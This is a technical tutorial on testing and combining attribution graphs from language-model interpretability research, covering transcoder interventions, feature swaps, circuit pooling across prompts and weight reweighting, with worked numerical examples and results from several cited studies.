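The graph overestimates the drop by 2.8, and attention accounts for 2.1 of that. The researcher should next check which heads' attention patterns changed. The split depends somewhat on the order in which components are freed, because a new attention pattern also changes what the hidden units receive. It is therefore worth repeating the test with attention freed first.

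### Changing a feature that writes to several layers

Intervening on a cross-layer transcoder feature can count its effect twice. Suppose a feature writes 4 to the MLP output at layer 2 and another 4 at layer 3. In the original model, layer 3 produces its 4 in response to layer 2. If we add 4 at both layers while the model runs, layer 3 produces 4 in response to the first addition and receives another 4 from the second, so it ends up with 8.

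Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, compute the altered MLP outputs for that range once, and hold them fixed. The MLPs after the range respond normally. The alternative, iterative patching, also recomputes the features inside the range. It captures more of the feature's effect, but errors build up each time the transcoder encodes and decodes the activations.

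Constrained patching nearly guarantees some results. Suppose the graph has a path from A to B to C to a token. When we suppress A, B's activation has to fall, because its input from A is a fixed weight times A's activation. The real test is whether C's activation and the token's probability also fall. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

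Ameisen and colleagues also keep every attention pattern at its original value during these experiments. Their tests can therefore detect flipped gates and compensation by later MLPs, but not errors that come from freezing attention. A graph that passes them all can still fail when the attention patterns are allowed to change.

### How well the graphs predicted the effects

On a sample of 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. A feature's influence along all paths predicted this change best, followed by its direct edge to the logit and then its activation. This supports their decision to prune by indirect influence.

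They also measured how each removal affected later features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72, and few pairs had a large influence without a large effect, or the reverse. But influence has no sign, so they compared only the sizes of the effects. A feature that raised another when the graph predicted a fall would still count as agreement. They held the MLP outputs fixed over three layers, so some of the agreement may come from direct effects that were almost certain to match the graph.

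In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change at one token position in both the local replacement model and the original, again with attention frozen. They measured the effects by subtracting the activations of an unaltered run. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

For example, suppose the original model's activations change by (10, 0) and the replacement model's change by (8, 6). Both changes have length 10, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. The squared error is 2² + 6² = 40, and dividing by the squared length of the original model's change gives a normalized error of 0.4. If the replacement model's change were three times as long, at (24, 18), the cosine similarity would still be 0.8, but the normalized error would be 5.2, compared with 1 for predicting no change.

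Over many layers, the direction of the predicted change gradually gets worse, while its size can become wildly wrong. Transcoders with more features, which reconstruct the MLPs more accurately, had larger errors in the size of the change. A transcoder can therefore match the model's activations better on ordinary text but respond less like the model when someone changes them. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities. Their error was lower after one layer but grew slightly faster in the largest ones.

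Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation divisors cause the errors in size. In the original model, a change that makes the stream longer also raises the divisor, which dampens the effect, but the replacement model keeps dividing by the old value. If this enlarged the change by an extra 20% at each layer, the change would be about six times too large after ten layers, though its direction could still be roughly right. The explanation is plausible, and letting the divisors respond in the replacement model would test it directly.

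According to these results, a graph is more useful for predicting which nearby features will change than how far the logit will move. Predictions across two or three layers are fairly reliable, but multiplying edges to estimate an early feature's effect on the logit gives a number that needs to be tested separately.

### Why the case studies look better than the averages

The interventions in the published case studies mostly worked, but they were a less demanding test of the graphs. Ameisen and colleagues changed whole groups of features at once and checked whether other groups moved in the expected direction. They also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

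The interventions were often stronger than removing a feature. In the "DAG" example, Ameisen and colleagues set each feature to the negative of its original value. Doing this to "say _A" barely changed the logit, and they saw an effect only when they set the feature to negative five times its original value. Such a result shows that the feature can affect the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the feature had much effect at its normal strength, so a report of an intervention should give the weakest change that worked.

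An intervention is more convincing evidence for the graph when it changes the output in a specific, predicted way than when it only makes performance worse. For "36+59=", the graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the final 6, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95. Only the last digit changed, which supports the claim that the paths are separate. Reversing the features for the final 9 instead gave 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the 8 in 98 (9 + 9 = 18), but it would predict 92 in the second case (6 + 6 = 12).

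Swapping features is a more specific test. Lindsey and colleagues graphed how a model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" features lowered the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged. The researchers then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce that answer.

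Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran 44,596 swaps of this kind on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, leaving attention free to respond. They suppressed the features labelled with one entity's concepts and amplified those labelled with another's. One set of control swaps used random features, with the same number from each layer. Another used the most influential features in the graphs, whatever their labels, until their total influence matched that of the labelled features. The table gives the percentage of swaps that produced the intended answer.

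| Question | Pairs | Labelled features | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| First name of a work's painter | 90 | 18.9 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

The labelled features clearly had a specific effect, and freezing attention can't explain it. But Birardi and Paulo searched for a strength that worked on each pair, starting from an amplification of 20, and counted the best combination of concepts. They ran a similar search for the controls. The results therefore show that the features can redirect an answer when amplified heavily, but not that the model normally relies on them to the same extent.

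The last column shows that a feature can have a high influence score for the "Austin" logit without helping to select Austin over Sacramento. Many of the most influential features are probably useful for both prompts, such as those that recognise a question about a capital.

### Keeping only the nodes in the graph

Removing nodes tests whether the model needs them. We can test whether they are enough by keeping them and removing everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* does this for a 12-layer model with the same design as GPT-2 small. It counts each hidden unit and each number in a head's output as a separate component.

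The test keeps some components at the position that makes the prediction, sets all the others there to zero, and lets the remaining ones recompute their values. Eight components were enough to produce the same token as the full model, while eight random ones never did in 115 predictions. Ranking components by their net contribution to the logit gives a set of 53 that accounts for 90% of it. Even a small graph based on contributions can therefore contain many more nodes than the model needs for its top answer.

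This is a demanding test because so many gates can change, but it covers only one position. The rest of the model still processes all the earlier words normally, and the eight components depend on the results. The test also checks only whether the top token stays the same, which could happen even if that token's probability changed a lot.

### Parts that matter on every prompt

Chen and colleagues tested whether their scores, averaged over 1,000 sentences, predict the damage from cutting a component's connections. They let every later gate respond to the cut. For later heads, the score is how much the component's contribution to the attention scores varies across positions, because adding the same amount to every attention score has no effect. For later MLPs, the score is the length of the vector that the component adds to the hidden units' sums.

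To cut a connection, they subtracted the component's output from what later attention layers or later MLPs receive, and measured the damage on 200 other sentences. The table gives the average rank correlation between score and damage within a layer for Pythia models.

| Parameters | Input to later attention | Input to later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| 410 million | 0.82 | 0.91 |
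| 1.4 billion | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.86 | 0.90 |

The correlations are lower for attention, where the effect on the output is less direct. They also come from only five components per layer, which Chen and colleagues chose to cover the range of scores. With five items, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9. The test shows that the scores separate important components from unimportant ones, but not that they can rank two components with similar scores.

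High credit can also have little to do with the task, as Chen and colleagues found when they compared prompts with and without a repeated name. The table shows the percentage of credit that several heads received as sources for the heads that suppress the repeated name. Layers and heads are numbered from 0.

| Source | Name repeats | No name repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, head 0 | 4.39 | 0.21 |
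| Layer 5, head 5 | 3.01 | 0.25 |
| Layer 0, head 11 | 13.86 | 14.40 |
| Layer 0, head 1 | 10.82 | 14.65 |

The heads in layers 3 and 5 lose more than 90% of their credit when the repetition disappears, while the two in layer 0 lose none.

The heads in layer 0 may still be necessary. One of the two, head 1, belongs to a group that earlier interventions had linked to detecting repeated names. A part that is constant across prompts can still be essential, just as removing a bias can break a layer. The matched prompt shows which credit is specific to the task, but testing whether the task fails without a part requires an intervention.

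Some tasks have no obvious matched prompt. Chen and colleagues also studied sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should choose a later year, but they had no version that removed the comparison and left the rest intact. Parts in the first layer again filled the top of most rankings, so the researchers reported a second set of rankings that excluded those parts. This made the other connections visible, but it required assuming in advance that the first-layer parts were uninteresting.

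### How far a frozen graph reaches

If a graph predicts well on one prompt, we also want to know how much the input can change before its predictions fail. Several 2026 papers measured how a model's response to small changes varies. Their linear maps use ordinary derivatives, so they include the gates' first-order response to a change, whereas a map that holds the gates fixed leaves it out.

Within one context, such maps can be very accurate. In *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026) held the vectors at all other positions fixed, measured how the last position's vector responds at each layer, and compressed the result to 32 dimensions. They used it to predict how much a small push at each layer would change the final score for a concept such as toxicity, then made the same pushes in the full model. The average rank correlation across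 layers between the predicted and actual changes was 0.77 for GPT-2 Small, 0.81 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.995 for GPT-2 Large.

The result is encouraging for small changes, though it covers three models from one old family. The correlation measures whether the map ranks the layers correctly for one direction per concept. It doesn't test whether the map can predict the effect of removing a feature, which is often a large change.

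The maps are less stable between prompts. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) computed each layer's map for the last token at 50 inputs to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They scored how closely the strongest output directions of each pair of maps aligned, from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was lower in the middle. Even for prompts about one concept, clouds, the score was around 0.5 in the middle layers.

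The maps differ most in the middle layers, where Ameisen and colleagues found many of the more abstract features and where a graph is therefore likely to be most interesting. An edge from a word's embedding to an early feature may well hold on a similar prompt, but assuming the same of an edge between two abstract features is riskier, even if the prompts share a topic.

High similarity can also come from computation that doesn't depend on the prompt. *Through the Looking Glass* reports that about three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear function of the layer's input, regardless of what the model is about to predict. Two prompts could share all of this computation and still differ in the few edges that determine their answers.

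Averaging over prompts doesn't solve the problem. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, compared individual maps from the middle layer to the last with their average, in four language models and on texts that included news, code and mathematics. They warn that an average map need not behave like any of the maps that went into it. To measure whether a change has the same effect in different contexts, they define

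context coherence = length of the average response / average length of the responses.

In the small network, a slight increase in x1 changes y at a rate of +1 at (3, 1) and −1 at (1, 3). The average response is 0 and the average length is 1, so the coherence is 0. An averaged map would show no effect of x1 on y, although the effect is equally strong at both points. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a text containing "today is opposite day", which changes how the model should process everything that follows.

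A single graph doesn't show which of its edges have high coherence, but a researcher can test this by making the same intervention on a second prompt. If suppressing a feature has the predicted effect on both prompts, the edge probably reflects something the prompts share. If the effect vanishes or changes sign on the second prompt, the researcher needs a new graph for that prompt.

### Units that another unit holds off

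So far, the tests have changed nodes that appear in the graph. A closed gate can matter just as much, but an inactive feature has no node because it contributes nothing. If another feature keeps it inactive, the graph omits that influence too.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answered "Basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it replied with an apology that it couldn't find a record of him. The apology came from "can't answer" features, which are on by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for known names and known answers switch them off.

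The following table uses invented numbers for one such feature, with a threshold of 0.

| | Michael Jordan | Michael Batkin |
|---|---|---|
| Input from features for any user's question | 4 | 4 |
| Input from known-name features | −6 | 0 |
| Sum | −2 | 4 |
| Activation of "can't answer" | 0 | 4 |

The graph for Jordan can show how the model arrived at "Basketball", but not why it answered at all. If we remove the known-name features, the frozen run keeps the "can't answer" feature at 0, so it predicts no change through that feature. In the free run, the feature's activation rises to 4 and pushes the model toward an apology. An effect that is much larger in the free run than in the frozen run may therefore indicate a suppressed feature.

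Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing the two prompts. The "can't answer" features were active for Batkin and weaker or inactive for Jordan, so the researchers traced the inputs to those features on the Jordan prompt. They could trace even inactive features because each feature's inputs still add up to a value, which they could divide among its sources. The researchers found negative edges from features for known names and known answers.

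The results of the interventions mostly matched the graph. Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced answers like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt didn't make the model refuse, and the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

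The same features helped explain a real error, in which the model was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and gave one he didn't write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised the name, and they reduced the activity of the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

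The comparison worked because the researchers already suspected that familiarity with the name mattered and chose prompts that differed in it. A pair that differed only in the sport, or in the wording of the question, would probably not have revealed the "can't answer" features. Matched prompts can therefore test a hypothesis about suppression, but researchers need to have the hypothesis first. The prompts should also differ in as little else as possible, because every other difference adds features to the list.

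Ameisen and colleagues suggest removing active features to find inactive ones that are "one ablation away" from switching on, a search that wouldn't need a hypothesis. In the example, removing the known-name input raises the sum from −2 to 4, so the search would find the "can't answer" feature. It would also find features that switch on without affecting the answer, so each candidate needs a second run that holds it at zero while the suppressing feature is still removed. If the answer then returns to normal, the candidate caused the change.

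A search that removes one feature at a time would miss a unit with two independent suppressors. If the unit's inputs are 4, −5 and −5, they sum to −6, and removing either suppressor raises the sum only to −1, which is still negative. The search would have to remove both at once, and a prompt with 1,000 active features has 499,500 pairs to try.

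## Combining graphs from many prompts

A graph that passes these tests still explains only one output. A claim about the model, such as how it adds two-digit numbers, has to cover many prompts, so the researcher needs a way to combine the graphs from those prompts.

Averaging edge weights can erase an edge that is present on every input. In the |x1 − x2| network, for example, the edge from x1 is +1 on some inputs and −1 on others, and these can cancel. Averaging contributions is also misleading. In the same network, x1 contributes 3 at (3, 1) and −1 at (1, 3), so its average is 1. The average for x2 is also 1, as if the network added its inputs.

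### Averages, unions, intersections and counts

Suppose we graph ten prompts for one task, five with one wording and five with another, and find these edges.

| Edge | First wording | Second wording | Average | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 50% |
| B to C | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 50% |
| D to C | 4 | −4 | 0 | 100% |
| E to C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 100% |
| F to C | 20 on one prompt, otherwise 0 | 0 | 2 | 10% |

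The average preserves typical strength, but it drops the edge from D and ranks F as high as E, although F matters on only one prompt. Averaging absolute values would keep the edge from D but lose its sign.

The union keeps every edge that appears on any prompt, so it is useful for checking whether an edge ever occurs. However, it can join an edge from A to B on one prompt with an edge from B to C on another, creating a path that no prompt used. It also keeps growing as we add prompts, because each new graph brings some accidental edges.

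The intersection keeps only the edges from D and E. These are the most general edges, but they may have little to do with the task. For example, some first-layer parts received high credit in Chen and colleagues' graphs whether or not a name was repeated. The intersection is also sensitive to pruning errors. If pruning correctly keeps an edge on 95% of prompts, and its errors are independent, the edge has only a 0.6% chance of being in the intersection of 100 graphs.

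Counting how often each edge appears tolerates such errors. A cutoff of 50% keeps everything except F's edge. But the counts don't show signs or strengths, or which edges occur together. The counts for the edges from A to B and from B to C would stay the same even if those edges always appeared on the same prompts.

Separate graphs for the two wordings show that D's edge changes sign and that the path from A to C never occurs. Making separate graphs requires knowing how to group the prompts, and as the groups get very small, we return to one graph per prompt. Storing each edge's value on every prompt is safest, because we can compute all the other summaries from those values.

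### Stating an edge with its condition

A combined graph loses less information if each edge comes with the condition under which it holds. Boutilier and colleagues developed this idea in 1996 for Bayesian networks, which are graphs of how the probabilities of variables depend on one another. They defined context-specific independence, in which two variables are independent given one value of a third variable but dependent given another. For a gate G that is either 0 or 1, this means

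P(B | A, G = 0) = P(B | G = 0)

P(B | A, G = 1) ≠ P(B | G = 1).

If B depends on A only when G is 1, an ordinary Bayesian network still needs an arrow from A to B, and that arrow doesn't show that A is irrelevant when G is 0. Boutilier and colleagues recorded this condition in a decision tree for B, in which A appears only on the branch where G is 1. For the small network, we can similarly record that the connection from x1 to y is +1 when x1 > x2 and −1 when x1 < x2.

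Causal discovery methods, which infer a graph of causes from data, usually assume that one fixed graph produced all the samples. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent standard normal variables. The correlation between x1 and y is zero, so a method that relies on correlations would omit the edge between them. A method that detects any kind of dependence would include the edge, because y tends to be larger when x1 is far from zero. But it would draw a single edge for two opposite effects and would not show when each one applies.

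The analogy with neural networks is imperfect, partly because soft gates are rarely exactly zero, so "independent" means that an effect is below some threshold, and many such effects can add up. Networks also compute gates from the same variables that the gates act on. In the Bayesian example, we can hold G fixed and vary A freely, but in the small network, lowering x1 far enough makes the condition x1 > x2 false.

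A language model also has far too many gates to list in a condition. A useful condition has to refer to something simpler, such as a property of the prompt or a few features.

### How much circuits vary within one task

Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) tested the counting rule on six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they defined the circuit as the 10% of parts with the largest estimated effect on the answer. They then pooled the parts that appeared in at least half of these circuits and measured how much of each prompt's circuit the pooled circuit contained.

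The median was 88.6% with attention heads and whole MLPs as parts, and 3.9% with individual hidden units. Stricter cutoffs reduced both. When a part had to appear on at least 85% of prompts, the average was 60.8% for heads and MLPs and practically zero for hidden units.

However, the pooled circuits of heads and MLPs were not specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Removing a task's own hidden units hurt that task far more than removing another task's units did, but few of those units recurred from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani also report preliminary evidence that features from sparse models aren't both consistent across prompts and specific to their tasks either.

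We would expect some of the consistency by chance. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLPs, so the top 10% is about 23 parts, and nearly all the parts in its pooled circuits were MLPs. If we chose 22 of the 26 MLPs at random for each prompt, each MLP would appear on about 85% of prompts, well above a 50% cutoff. A high rate of reuse is therefore informative only when compared with the rate for randomly chosen parts of the same kinds.

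The results also depend on the scoring method. A second method, based on relevance propagation, gave a specificity gap of 5.4 points, compared with 0.7 for the first. The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average (shared parts divided by all parts in either circuit), while the first method's circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Graphs made with different methods shouldn't be pooled, because the differences between methods could easily hide the differences between prompts.

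### One circuit can contain two mechanisms

Testing a pooled circuit on the data it came from doesn't show whether the circuit mixes several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by combining addition problems with prompts that list which object is in which box and then ask about one box. They averaged the edge scores over all the prompts and kept the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

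The table shows each circuit's faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's preference for the correct answer remains when all edges outside the circuit carry values from an altered prompt. A circuit that scores 1 matches the full model, and one that scores 0 does no better than an empty circuit.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
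| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit, although neither single-task circuit works on the other task. It is close to a union of parts of the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% were in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit, and 2% in neither.

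The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues built variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, both circuits worked on the other variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list scored 0.93 on the first object but 0.27 on the eighth.

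A one-way success is hard to interpret because one variant may use everything the other uses and more, or the two may use different mechanisms that partly overlap. Even so, a circuit from a single variant evidently shouldn't be presented as the circuit for the whole task.

### Different circuits can do the same computation

The opposite mistake is to treat every difference between two graphs as a difference in how the model works. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a task whose prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model should then produce the target. They varied how common the words were in the training data but kept the task the same.

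One study extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. For each model, it extracted three circuits for each of four word-frequency bands and three for a mixed condition. The circuits differed between bands and were larger for rarer words, but edges specific to one band also improved performance on the others. In every model with more than 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

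Circuits from repeated runs within a single band also differed. If two edges can do the same job, a pruning algorithm may keep either one, and a slight change in the prompts can affect which one it keeps. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and confirmed that the two rules used different components by removing some of them. Their procedure found the difference. However, their circuits connect whole components and treat all token positions alike, so the frequency bands could still differ in finer details.

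Testing the circuits with every outgoing edge of each selected part, instead of only the selected edges, raised their accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A test of a pooled graph should therefore remove every edge that the graph omits, including those that start at parts it contains.

Both papers suggest running one group's circuit on the other group's prompts instead of relying on overlap. Among Rai and colleagues' pairs, the median edge overlap was only slightly higher when both circuits transferred (0.54) than when neither did (0.45).

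### Finding groups of prompts

Researchers don't have to choose the groups in advance. Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each of many prompts in which a model should choose between two names (*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, 2026). Their method splits each attention score into signals. Each signal is the output of one earlier part of the model along one direction that the attention head can read. The method removes the most important signals until the head's attention weight falls below a threshold, and the removed signals become the circuit's edges.

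They then measured the overlap between each pair of circuits and clustered similar ones. GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clusters, one for each order of the names. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording of the sentence. So the right groups depend on the model as well as the task.

For each cluster, Franco and colleagues picked the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others as the representative. Unlike a union or an average, this circuit comes from one real prompt, so it can't contain a path assembled from different prompts. It can still include details peculiar to that prompt.

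The two representatives for GPT-2 shared an important head, which attends to the correct name and copies it to the output. But the signals that reached this head were very different. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is the second name, and several earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the answer is the first name, the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are only suggestive. Still, a pooled graph of heads would show the same head in both cases without showing that its input signals differ.

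This distinction had already appeared in 2024, when *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* compared one prompt of this kind with a version in which the two names were swapped, and found the same heads but completely different features. In that paper, a "global" graph reaches the final output and a "local" one explains an intermediate feature, so neither term refers to pooling over prompts. The paper acknowledges that its results may not generalise to other inputs.

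Heads shared between different prompts sometimes do the same thing in each. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that demonstrate a task with examples and prompts that describe it in an instruction. On average, 73% of the heads that represent the task were the same for both kinds of prompt, and these heads also produced the same outputs.

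Rai and colleagues clustered prompts by their most important edges. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits failed in both directions, the two variants fell mostly into different clusters. The clusters' circuits showed a clear division between the variants in four of the seven pairs, while random groups showed a clear division in two of the seven. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping, so a researcher should always compare the clusters with random groups of the same size.

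The number of clusters depends on the similarity threshold. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) compared circuits for 64 kinds of arithmetic problem. At a threshold of 0.6, the circuits formed about five clusters, including one for problems whose two numbers have the same number of digits. At 0.4, they formed a single cluster. A claim such as "the model has five ways of doing arithmetic" therefore needs to include the threshold and some evidence that the five circuits don't work for one another's problems.

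### Features that are too specific to pool

Graphs of features are harder to combine, because similar prompts may activate different features with nearly the same role. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became less general as the transcoder grew, so a larger transcoder can make individual graphs more accurate but harder to combine.

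An intersection of the twelve graphs would contain no "say during" feature, and a union would contain many without showing that they do the same thing. Smaller transcoders might help, but they capture less of the computation. Grouping features by role before combining the graphs is more promising.

Birardi and Paulo grouped the features of one graph by how they respond to a few related prompts. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one feature was most active on "is". On the related prompts, it was also active on "the" and "as", mostly just before the word "capital". So they labelled it "say capital" instead of treating it as a detector for "is".

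Their rules placed 458 of that graph's 1,182 features into eight groups, including "Texas" and "say Austin". They tested the groups by trying to redirect the answer for each of 49 other states to Austin. This worked for 40 states, compared with 38 with features that people had grouped by hand for the Dallas prompt and none with random features. With such groups, a researcher can count how often "a state" leads to "say its capital" across prompts, even if each prompt uses different features. But merging features can hide real differences in how they are used, so the original features are worth keeping.

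### Weights that all prompts share

Instead of combining graphs, we can start from the weights that all prompts share. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* proposed transcoders partly because tracing circuits through individual hidden units tends to mix behaviour on one input with behaviour in general. For two transcoder features, the direct path through the residual stream has a weight that is the same on every prompt, apart from normalisation:

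shared weight = (sum of the source's output vectors up to the target's layer) · (target's input vector).

One feature's contribution to another can vary even when the weight between them is the same across prompts. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* describes a feature that is active inside square brackets and gets most of its input from an opening-bracket feature. The opening-bracket feature supplied 102.6% of the first feature's activation inside a nested bracket, and 314.2% after the inner bracket closed, because a closing-bracket feature was then subtracting from the total. Most of the input also passed through an attention head, whose weights change with the text.

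Interference is a more serious problem. Millions of features share the residual stream, so almost any two have a nonzero weight between them, even if they are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a "say a game name" feature, and many had no clear relation to games.

They therefore reweighted each connection by how the two features are active together over a large set of texts:

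reweighted connection = shared weight × average(source activation × target activation) / average(target activation).

The ratio is the source's average activation, with the most weight on tokens where the target is strongly active. After reweighting, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense. The invented example below shows how the same formula can mislead.

| Target feature | Shared weight | Weighted average of source activation | Reweighted connection |
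|---|---|---|---|
| Often active with the source | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Active only when the source is very strong | 0.05 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Unrelated to the source, never active with it | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off by the source whenever it is active | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The third connection is interference, so removing it is correct. The fourth has a real effect, because the target would be active if the source didn't suppress it. Both have the same weight and zero co-activation, so co-activation can't be used to distinguish them. Known names switch off "can't answer" features through connections like the fourth.

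The second connection now outranks the first, although its weight is ten times smaller. Ameisen and colleagues also saw extremely small weights become strong connections after reweighting. The method also leaves out paths through attention heads. A researcher should therefore compare both rankings, and test large negative weights separately by removing the source and checking whether the target switches on.

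### Addition over 10,000 prompts

Interference is also less of a problem if we study only the features that are active on a narrow set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition, using all 10,000 problems with two numbers from 0 to 99. They kept the 2,931 features in their 18-layer model that were active on at least 10 problems and examined the shared weights between them.

Most of the connections in this smaller set make sense. Features for one of the numbers lead to "lookup table" features for combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These lead to features for the sum. For example, features that promote answers ending in 5 receive input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8. The graph for 36 + 59 is one case of this structure. However, the shared weights don't explain how attention brings the two numbers together.

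The lookup features are necessary because a feature adds up its inputs before applying its activation function. Its input for a problem is therefore a term for the first number plus a term for the second, so

input(1+4) + input(2+3) = input(1+3) + input(2+4).

If 1+4 and 2+3 are both above a feature's threshold, at least one of 1+3 and 2+4 must be too. Such a feature can't detect a sum of 5 in one step, because it also responds to a different sum.

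Ameisen and colleagues also plotted each feature's activation on a grid of all 10,000 addition problems. The plots corrected some labels they had based on ordinary text. They had taken one feature to represent any sum ending in 5, but it responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. This check relies on a complete list of problems, and no such list exists for refusals or uses of "during", so a label that fits every prompt examined so far may still be too broad.
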